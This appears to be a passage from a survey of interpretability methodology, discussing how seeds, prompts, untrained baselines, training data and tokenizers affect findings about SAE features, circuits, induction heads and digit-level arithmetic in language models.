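Both studies probably overstate how well features reproduce, because all their SAEs saw the data in the same order. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a shared data order makes features easier to match, and acknowledges that its own experiments on Pythia and GPT-2 have this limitation. Features that match closely may still do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied the image model DINOv2, suggests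 reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output as well as how many point in similar directions.

### Changing the inputs

Circuits can differ even when the network and the method stay the same, because each one comes from a particular set of prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It then took the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits and measured how much of each example's circuit they covered. The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they were single neurons inside the MLPs.

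The same computation can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on the size of the pieces being compared. The high figure is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because many of the recurring parts were MLPs that also appeared in the circuits of unrelated tasks. Two circuit-finding algorithms, applied to the same model and task, produced circuits with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while one of those algorithms gave an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks. If two papers report different circuits for two models, the difference may therefore come from the algorithms they used.

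In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was copying. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in Pythia's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of words and used each set to extract a circuit from each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

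In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different bands shared few of their links, with an average overlap of 0.37, but repeat draws from the same band produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.39. The gap was statistically reliable, and a similar gap appeared in all five models, but it was tiny compared with the variation between repeats. Someone with only one circuit per band would not have had the same-band figure for comparison, and could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

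They then tested what the links found in only one band did. Adding these links to the ones common to every band improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the links shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits looked different but were mostly interchangeable samples of one mechanism.

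A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have found a real difference. The tests were checked on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. The same procedure detected the difference in six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests could still miss specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

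Some changes to the inputs matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares variants of a task that differ in structure, such as the order of the names in a prompt, and not just in vocabulary. A circuit found on one variant worked on the other in fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested. Pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. The pairs that failed in both directions still shared more of their links than Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits in Pythia 1.4B. The two studies selected links differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is a better test.

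When only one circuit is needed, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting it several times and keeping the links that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments.

### Comparing with an untrained model

Repeating a study with many seeds shows how much a result varies, but not whether it depends on what the model learned. A method could give the same high score every time because of the text it processes or the design of the network. Researchers can check for this by running the method on a network with the same design but random parameters, which has learned nothing.

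In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used untrained models, as well as trained models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In one version, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else. They then trained SAEs on each network and had a language model write explanations for a sample of features. To score each explanation, they showed the language model texts with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, using the explanation, whether the feature had activated on those tokens.

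In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. Common measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations were often similar too. The scores fell nearly to chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the network could not recognise repeated tokens.

That last comparison suggests that the scores reflected features that respond to a single word, which are very easy to explain. An SAE can learn such features even from a random network, because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect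 if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

The gap between trained and randomised networks depends on the model and the data. In Pythia 70M, randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. Another study found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where many concepts are rare and correspond closely to particular words. They claim only that a high average explanation score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models.

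Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial solution. They trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found, like Heap and colleagues, that the features could get high explanation scores. But when they trained the SAE again with a different seed, few of the features reappeared, whereas a large share did for the trained GPT-2. Feature stability therefore distinguished the two networks, which explanation scores would not have done reliably.

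Other measures pass the untrained-model check easily. In the repeated-sequence test that Fittschen and colleagues used for induction heads, a randomly initialised model scored about 0.006, roughly what evenly spread attention would give. They counted a head as an induction head only if it scored above 0.3.

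## Choosing the training data

The mechanisms a model learns depend on its training data. A randomly initialised network has no induction heads, for example, and training produces them only if copying from earlier text helps to predict the next token. Similarly, children's stories contain few sentences about capital cities, so a researcher who looks for a circuit that recalls capitals in a model trained on them will probably find nothing, however good the method is.

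Even facts that the data does contain can be too rare for a method to pick up. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, took relations such as the capital of a country and asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector for the subject ("France") in a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer ("Paris"). The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They then used the map to edit subject vectors, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, and counted how often the answer changed as intended. In OLMo 7B, a model that the non-profit Ai2 released with its training data, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once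 subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J, an older open model, and about 4,000 in OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time, so the linear map didn't capture the mechanism producing the answers. Researchers would conclude that the model represents facts linearly if they studied only common facts, but that it mostly doesn't if they studied only stars. The evidence is correlational because nobody retrained the models with different frequencies, and rare relations may differ from common ones in other ways.

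### Stories, web text or artificial sequences

Synthetic stories are popular for training small research models. The best-known dataset, TinyStories (2023), consists of short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in simple language. It was designed to keep grammar and simple reasoning but leave out most factual knowledge, so that a very small network could learn to write coherent English. The dataset therefore suits studies of how a model tracks who "she" refers to, but not studies of how models store facts.

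Web text is closer to what production models train on, and models trained on it can learn a much wider range of mechanisms. But it is harder to tell why any of these mechanisms formed, because a web corpus contains code, recipes, legal notices and a lot of boilerplate.

When researchers use artificial sequences, they write the rule that generates each token, so they know exactly what there is to learn and can change one property at a time. But they may leave out the property that matters in language. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) criticizes many synthetic set-ups for using flat sequences, which lack the nested structure of sentences. Adding structure is not always enough. Fittschen and colleagues used a bracket language designed to be hierarchical, but models trained on it developed no induction heads, whereas models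 trained on English reduced to part-of-speech tags did.

They also found that a network that started from an English-trained one benefited mostly from inheriting a mechanism, the induction circuit. They wrote this circuit by hand into a random network, using a few measurements from the English-trained network but none of its weights. After another 30 million words of English, the network with the hand-built circuit predicted text as well as one that had started from the full English-trained network. The benefit didn't last, because a network with an ordinary random start soon formed its own circuit. Starting from English cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 45% after 10 million words but by only about 1% after 300 million, when starting from brackets worked slightly better. A comparison at a single training length could therefore have ranked either English or brackets first.

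### Stock phrases in the weights

A more specific problem with TinyStories is that its stories are very alike. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of them and "there was a little" in 28%. They made a replacement, SimpleStories, with about two million stories each in English and Japanese. A model wrote the stories from prompts that each set a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, and often the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in the English version, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories.

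To see whether this mattered inside a model, they trained two one-layer models, one on each dataset, with a design that lets researchers read associations straight from the weights. Their MLPs are bilinear, meaning that they multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying the usual non-linear one. The score of each output token then depends on a table of weights for pairs of input tokens, such as the weight with which "three" and "little" together promote "pigs". Attention determines which earlier tokens enter these pairs. If one sets attention aside, the current token can pair only with itself, and a single matrix remains. Leaving out normalisation, its entry for input token $a$ and output token $o$ is

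$$M_{a\to o} = u_o^{\top} D\,(W e_a \odot V e_a)$$

where $e_a$ is the vector for $a$, $W$ and $V$ are the two linear functions, $\odot$ multiplies their results number by number, $D$ writes the product back to the residual stream, and $u_o$ turns it into a score for $o$. A large positive entry means that the MLP strongly promotes $o$ straight after $a$.

The matrix has about 10 million entries. Most follow a bell curve, with a long tail of unusually large ones, and Finke and colleagues sorted the 10,000 most extreme. In both models, many of these linked two pieces of a word that the tokenizer had split, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model had more pairs of whole words. Its largest entry linked the marker that opens a story to "once", and the entry linking "once" to "upon" was in the top 100. Between 6% and 10% of the TinyStories model's outliers involved stray characters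 such as "œ" and "€", probably left in some stories by encoding errors. In the SimpleStories model, the largest entry linked "anx" to "iety", and a representative sample of the top 100 had only one pair of whole words, "want to".

Researchers who find a striking feature in a TinyStories model should check whether it reflects a stock phrase. Recall of a stock phrase can also be mistaken for copying from earlier in the text. A model can complete "once upon a" from memory, so completing it a second time in the same story is no evidence that an induction head copied it from the first. Tests on repeated random tokens avoid this problem.

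Finke and colleagues' comparison of one-layer models doesn't show that circuits in deeper models are easier to understand after training on SimpleStories. They compared one model per dataset and reported no repeats with other seeds. The matrix leaves out attention, and a one-layer transformer normally can't form an induction circuit, which needs two layers. The large weights for frequent pairs are unsurprising, and I would expect the same in deeper models. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that ease of interpretation still depends on researchers' own judgement.

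SimpleStories has a practical advantage for probing because each story comes with labels from the prompt used to generate it, but the labels are noisy. A language model recovered the correct topic from the text for 49% of stories, but the correct style for only about 15%.

### Repeated pairs and induction heads

The best evidence on how data produces a particular mechanism concerns induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, worked mainly with a two-layer GPT-2-type model with eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters. They trained it from scratch many times, each time on a billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 corpus, and tracked its strongest induction head using the repeated-random-token test.

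They first varied the context size, the number of tokens in each training sequence, from 4 to 2,048. At 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. This could easily have been missed in the raw scores, since a head with only four tokens to look at will often attend to the right one by luck, and would need a score of 0.72 to count as better than chance. Short sequences also contain little to copy. More than 95% of those with 16 tokens or fewer had no pair of tokens that appeared again in the same order.

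To separate repetition from length, they held the context size fixed and selected natural sequences so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. No induction heads formed at a 30% share. Above that, larger shares produced stronger heads and a steeper rise. They detected no effect on when the rise began, but the correlation was −0.64 across only a handful of models, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

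Counting repeated pairs turns out to be too crude. Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into two quantities:

- *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence.
- *Reliability* is how often, after a token reappears, the next token is the one that followed it before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C. That makes two successes out of four repeated tokens, so the reliability is 0.5.

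They then generated 64-token sequences from the word-pair statistics of CC100, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each, and trained 60 models on different combinations. The combinations that produced induction heads were separated from the rest by a fairly clear boundary:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The boundary for forming induction heads lies at a reliability of about 0.89 when the frequency is 0.01, 0.37 when it is 0.1, and 0.16 when it is 0.9. Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads.

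This may explain why the bracket language failed. It has only 128 tokens, so nearly every token in a long sequence is a repeat, but what followed a bracket last time barely helps predict what follows it now. Fittschen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Aoyama and colleagues also replaced the CC100 statistics with nine artificial sets of transition probabilities. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, none produced induction heads. With frequency at 0.1 and reliability at 0.3, close to the boundary, only one did, which combined word-like categories with a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. When both were 0.9, heads formed whenever each token's probability depended on the previous token. When it didn't, the attention test detected no induction heads, but the models still predicted repeated tokens well. Either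 another mechanism did the copying or the test missed the heads, so a study of artificial data needs more than one measure.

The boundary poorly predicts whether models trained on real text will form induction heads. No model in the grid formed them at a reliability of 0.1, but models trained on 64-token sequences from CC100 did, even though those sequences average only 0.07. A likely reason is that some passages of real text repeat a lot and most hardly at all, while the generated sequences all repeated at the same rate.

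Web corpora differ considerably in how much they repeat. Aoyama and colleagues measured these averages in sequences of 1,024 tokens, using GPT-2's tokenizer:

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma (used for OLMo) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile (used for Pythia) | 0.67 | 0.54 |

CC100 and FineWeb are web crawls, while Dolma and the Pile also include other sources. The figures for the Pile vary widely between sequences.

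Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the effect of changing only a small part of such a corpus. They estimated how much each training sequence had contributed to an induction head in Pythia. The most influential sequences included XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of repeated nonsense. They then retrained four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 160 million parameters, over the part of training when the heads form. The heads formed later when the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, were left out, and earlier when those sequences were repeated. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect.

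The heads still eventually reached similar strength in every version. They even began to form when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the sequences during part of that stretch. Ordinary text apparently contains far more repetition than induction heads need to form, so a moderate change of web corpus will probably affect when they form more than whether they do. A late change may have even less effect. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the same five heads made up the induction circuit of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model before and after its training data switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText. This was an easy test, because both corpora are English web text and the training on OpenWebText was short.

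### How many tokens it takes

Induction heads appear early, and how early depends on the training settings. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight segments to each model's curve of scores and took the first bend as the moment when the heads began to form. Across 35 models, they could predict the number of updates before that moment from the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context size $C$:

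$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of tokens seen by then is

$$N = U B C \approx e^{13.26} \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. For a small run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens,

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens}$$

which takes about 2,800 updates. For Pythia's settings, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens,

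$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or about 390 updates. The larger batch brings the heads forward in updates but delays them in tokens, by a factor of 18 here. Two papers that date the same event in different units could easily seem to disagree.

Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and adding model size did not improve the prediction. Fittschen and colleagues' experiment is an independent check because it used another architecture, tokenizer and corpus. With their 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the law gives about 39 million tokens, or roughly 27 million words. This is within the observed range, as their randomly initialised model formed its induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words.

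The law is less certain for large training runs. For batches of two million tokens, its only evidence comes from six Pythia models with identical settings. It has no term for the data or the tokenizer. Aoyama and colleagues also saw signs that very long contexts may delay the heads. The law predicts when the rise begins, which is probably why Tigges and colleagues, who looked for fully formed heads in Pythia, found them later, at about 2 billion tokens.

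### Which checkpoints to look for

Suppose a model suite has a checkpoint at step 0 and the next at step 1,000, after 4 billion tokens. With 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each update, the law implies that induction heads should start forming after about 1.3 billion tokens, near step 300. The network is still random at the first checkpoint, and the heads have probably finished forming by the second. Neither these checkpoints nor later ones can show whether the heads formed suddenly or gradually, or whether previous-token heads formed well before them or at the same time.

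Aoyama and colleagues ruled out the original OLMo models for this reason. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their final vectors into predictions, ran into the same difficulty and compared several public suites:

| Suite | Early checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 | Some before step 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |
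| OpenLLaMA 3B | First at step 2,500 |
| TinyLlama | First at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens |

Even Pythia's checkpoints give only a rough date, because the predicted start, near step 390, falls between those at steps 256 and 512, and the next is at step 1,000. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides extra checkpoints from a separate run that began with the same initial parameters. A study that combines these with the original checkpoints is therefore following two training runs, and Ai2 warns that performance may differ slightly between them.

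The version of a suite matters too. *Pythia* (2023) reports that, for the first release, EleutherAI trained the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters on batches of 4 million tokens and the others on batches of 2 million. By the timing law, induction heads form after about 55% more tokens when the number of sequences per batch doubles, so a researcher comparing model sizes in that release could have mistaken an effect of batch size for one of model size. EleutherAI then retrained the whole suite on batches of 2 million tokens and added the checkpoints before step 1,000.

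### What to record and what to change

A paper should name the corpus and its version, describe how the developers filtered and mixed it, and give the number of tokens and passes through the data. It should also report the batch size in sequences, the context size, and the position of each checkpoint in both steps and tokens. The same applies to any fine-tuning data. The most useful additional figure is how often the data contains the pattern the mechanism is thought to use. For copying, this means how often text repeats and how reliably the repeat predicts what comes next. For a fact, it means how often the subject and answer appear together.

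If a developer hasn't disclosed the data, researchers may still be able to estimate some of these figures. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo that uses how well the linear maps worked to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. On GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of answer terms, compared with 42% for a predictor that used the model's probabilities and accuracy. But it could also be badly wrong, and overestimated the count for the constellation Boötes by a factor of 346. Researchers can use such estimates to flag facts that may be rare in the data, but not as a substitute for counting.

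Researchers who can retrain should change only the property of the data that they think produces the mechanism. Swapping TinyStories for web text changes vocabulary, topics, length and repetition at once. For an induction head, a better test is to replace sequences that contain repeated pairs with sequences that don't, while keeping the initial parameters, tokenizer, batch size, context size and number of tokens the same. A control run should replace the same number of randomly chosen sequences, and both runs should be repeated with several seeds. With Pythia, researchers can save money by restarting from a checkpoint just before the heads form, but they should continue training well past that point, because the change may delay the mechanism rather than prevent it.

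## Choosing the tokenizer

A researcher who trains a model from scratch has to choose the tokenizer first, because the model learns one vector for each token in the vocabulary. An existing model comes with its tokenizer. The tokenizer affects the task the model learns, although researchers usually treat it only as input preparation. A language model produces one token per forward pass (one run through all its layers), so the tokenizer determines how much of an answer the model must work out in each pass.

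The tokenizer's effect is clearest with numbers. Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it splits "347 + 231 =" into four tokens and has to produce 578 as a single token. Gemma 2 has number tokens only for single digits, so it splits the same sum into eight tokens and at first has to produce only the 5. It doesn't have to produce the 7 and the 8 until the next two steps, when its input also includes the digits it has already written.

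A random guess at a three-digit answer is equally likely to be right whether the tokenizer uses one token per digit or one token for the whole number, since $(1/10)^3 = 1/1000$. But during training, single-digit tokens give the model a signal for each digit, while a multi-digit token gives it one signal for the whole answer, with no partial credit for getting some digits right.

### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

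An ordinary language model uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so comparing Llama 3 with Gemma 2 can't show whether input or output tokenization matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two by training small transformers on three-digit addition. Some models read single digits and wrote whole numbers, some did the reverse, and the rest used the same scheme for both. All had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens. The training loss covered only the answer. They trained each of the four combinations with ten seeds at each of 18 optimiser settings, for a total of 720 models.

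They then took the five most accurate checkpoints for each combination and trained linear probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model starts its answer. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Average accuracy on sums | Digits a probe could read in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
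| Single-digit | Single-digit | 100% | Only the one due next |
| Multi-digit | Single-digit | 98.6% | Only the one due next |
| Single-digit | Multi-digit | 98.9% | All three |
| Multi-digit | Multi-digit | 85.3% | All three, though the units less clearly |

Which digits probes can read depends on how the model writes its answer. Models that write one digit at a time had computed the first digit by the equals sign, but probes for the other two digits scored between 10% and 18%. Models that write the whole number at once had computed all of its digits by then, regardless of how they read the input.

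Accuracy depends less clearly on the output tokens. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that output tokens drive performance too, and the learning curves at one optimiser setting support this, since models with single-digit output learned faster and more reliably than those with multi-digit output. But in the best checkpoints, only the models with multi-digit tokens in both input and output did clearly worse. Models with single-digit input and multi-digit output scored about as well as those with the reverse. Multi-digit output may make the task harder to learn without preventing a model from learning it, provided the input shows the digits separately.

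A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The researchers therefore tried more powerful probes with a hidden layer and got much the same results. In models with multi-digit input and single-digit output, these probes found some trace of the later digits in the models' middle layers, but none in the last layer. The researchers suspect that the probes were doing part of the addition themselves.

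### Why the digits ran backwards

That experiment reversed the digits of every number, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. With the units first, each digit of the sum depends only on digits and carries to its left, so the model can get it right without computing later digits. This makes reversed order the cleanest test of whether training on one digit at a time leaves later digits unrepresented.

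In ordinary text, a three-digit number starts with the hundreds digit. In 347 + 255 = 602, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the units carry into the tens and the tens carry into the hundreds. A model that writes the answer from left to right can't reliably produce the 6 without first working out whether the tens carry. Reversing the digits matters mainly for models that write one digit at a time. If a model uses multi-digit tokens on both sides of the equation, reversal only changes which token stands for which number.

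Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in the normal order. In the models with single-digit output, linear probes on the last layer now gave these results:

| Input tokens | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Multi-digit | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

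They take this as evidence that a model works out later digits when the current one depends on them. This reading is reasonable, but the two rows also differ greatly from each other, even though both kinds of model write single digits. In the normal order, the input scheme strongly affects what a probe can read. The finding that only the output side matters therefore holds for the reversed order, which is rare in language model use. The normal-order probes used only a few checkpoints for each combination, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

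### Digit circuits in larger models

This conclusion seems to contradict one the same group reached a year earlier. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) reported that language models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, whether they read numbers as single digits or as multi-digit tokens. The study covered Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which use multi-digit tokens, and Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit ones.

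To find the circuits, they scored each MLP neuron by how well its activation distinguished sums at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3 in the units. They grouped the high-scoring neurons by position and tested each group with activation patching. For example, they ran 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons handle only the units, the answer should change to 573.

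In Llama 3 8B, patching the neuron group for the units digit changed the prediction to the expected mixture of digits for 51% of pairs, compared with 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In both models, the expected answer gained more probability than any other mixture of digits from the two sums, so the groups seem to specialise by position. The separation was only partial, because patching the units or the tens in the 8B model gave the expected answer less than half of the probability that the original answer lost. The groups were also large, and together contained an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer examined in Llama 3 8B.

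The results for Gemma 2 were quite different. At the equals sign, 70–90% of the MLP neurons in each late layer responded to the hundreds digit. A large group responded to the tens digit in layers 28 to 31 and then mostly disappeared. No neurons passed the threshold for the units digit. The claim in the paper's abstract that the circuits exist regardless of tokenization is therefore too strong.

On this reading, the two studies agree. The models with multi-digit tokens prepare all three digits before they answer, both in the small experiment and in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Gemma 2 resembles the small models that read and write single digits in the normal order, where a probe could decode the second digit only weakly and the third hardly at all. Gemma presumably handles the units digit later, when it has to write it, but the researchers measured only the first step. Its "hundreds circuit" may be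 a circuit for whichever digit comes next.

The larger models are weaker evidence about the cause, because Gemma 2 was the only one with single-digit tokens and it also differs from the others in training data, architecture and size. The small models show that the output scheme can produce this pattern, and the Gemma 2 result is consistent with that explanation.

### When a whole sum fits in one token

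The length of the numbers also matters, because any tokenization scheme splits a long enough number. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition, using Llama 3's tokenizer. Some models added numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into tokens of up to three digits. Others added numbers whose sum was at most 999, so every number was a single token.

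The researchers looked for periodic features, meaning that the vectors for number tokens group numbers by their remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Earlier work had found such features in many language models. In nine-digit addition, each output block satisfies

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching blocks of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. If the blocks are 700 and 600 with no carry, the model writes 300 and carries 1 to the next block. It therefore has to learn about remainders. Sums that never exceed 999 don't wrap around in this way, so the task doesn't require remainders at all.

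With nine-digit numbers, linear probes recovered the remainders almost perfectly from the token vectors under both optimisers. With three-digit numbers, probe accuracy stayed near chance, and the structure of the vectors varied with the optimiser and the seed. Under AdamW, only one of the two seeds eventually produced a model that could add unfamiliar pairs. Baeumel and colleagues trained models on nearly the same task, using multi-digit tokens on both sides, and those models were also unreliable across seeds.

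The two tasks differ in more than the number of tokens. Three-digit addition has only about 500,000 possible problems, the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times, and there were just two seeds per optimiser. Even so, the three-digit models are a poor guide to a transformer of the same size that Fu and colleagues trained on web text with the same tokenizer. That transformer developed readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, whereas anyone who studied only the three-digit models might conclude that transformers have no stable way of representing numbers.

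### What papers report about number tokens

Researchers rarely report how their models tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues searched the main natural language processing conferences of 2024 and 2025 for papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning and found 120 that tested language models. Only 11, or about 9%, stated how the models tokenize numbers. Another 83, or 69%, compared models with single-digit tokens to models with multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 used only one kind of model, and 6 included a model whose tokenizer Baeumel and colleagues couldn't check.

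Most of these papers measure performance, so the survey doesn't show how often interpretability papers make the same omission. It also doesn't show that the comparisons are wrong. The researchers point out that the effect could be negligible in one paper and decisive in another, and that readers can't tell which unless the paper reports the scheme.

The model's name is not a reliable guide, since several developers have used both schemes:

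| Multi-digit tokens | Single-digit tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | Llama 2 |
| Phi-4 | Phi-3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
| GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, OLMo 2 | Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to 2.5 |

A study that compares arithmetic in Llama 2 and Llama 3 changes the task as well as the model, because the two models split numbers into tokens differently. Tokenizers that use multi-digit tokens also differ from each other. Llama 3 has a token for every number up to 999, but GPT-2's vocabulary is less regular and includes some longer numbers, such as 1700.

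For circuit studies, the main consequence is that "the addition circuit" can refer to different things in different models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes sums of one- and two-digit numbers. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 give each answer as one token, while Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 write it digit by digit. To measure accuracy fairly, the benchmark lets each model write as many tokens as it needs and checks the whole answer. But a circuit traced from the equals sign to the next token explains the whole answer in Llama and only the first digit in Gemma. Researchers who compare the two should state this difference or trace Gemma's later digits as well.

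### Vocabulary size in small models

Researchers who train their own model also have to choose its vocabulary size. A large vocabulary can take up most of a small model's parameters. With 128-dimensional embeddings, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens need about 6.4 million parameters for the embedding matrix alone. The smallest SimpleStories model has 1.25 million parameters in total, about a fifth as many.

*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens for models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the experiment would have measured the effects of an oversized vocabulary as well as the behaviour of the transformer layers it was meant to study.

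To test a smaller vocabulary, Finke and colleagues made a 4,096-token tokenizer for SimpleStories, starting from an alphabet that included common prefixes and suffixes such as "un" and "ing". They trained the same 12-layer design with this tokenizer and with GPT-2's. A GPT model rated 200 stories from each version on a 100-point scale. The version with the smaller vocabulary scored 26.7 points higher for coherence and 27.5 points higher for overall quality.

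The small vocabulary also reduced the parameter count from about 65 million to 35 million. The smaller model wrote the better stories, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. Vocabulary size may not be the only cause, though, because the two tokenizers also use different algorithms and only one was designed for these stories. Training a tokenizer of GPT-2's type at the smaller size would have helped to separate these causes, but the researchers did not do this.

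More importantly for interpretability, they measured the quality of the text but did not compare the two versions' internals. A small vocabulary could make a model harder to interpret in some respects, because it splits more words into pieces that the model has to put back together. In the one-layer TinyStories model that Finke and colleagues examined, about 80% of the 100 strongest token-pair weights joined pieces of a single word. A researcher who wants to study how a model relates whole words may prefer a larger vocabulary, even if the stories are worse.

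Changing the vocabulary also makes the usual measure of prediction error misleading. A model with long tokens makes fewer predictions over the same text, and each one covers more of it, so the average loss per token isn't comparable. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes solves this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i)}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Here $p(t_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers who want to match two models on ability before comparing their circuits should use this measure or accuracy on a shared task.

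### Keeping only single-token words

Circuit studies often avoid the tokenizer's effects by choosing words that are one token each. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual reason: it keeps prompts aligned. If every name, place and object is one token, corresponding words always have the same position, and a researcher can swap activations between prompts without shifting the tokens that follow. The same paper studied three-letter acronyms but traced only the last letter, so that the answer would be one token, as in its other tasks.

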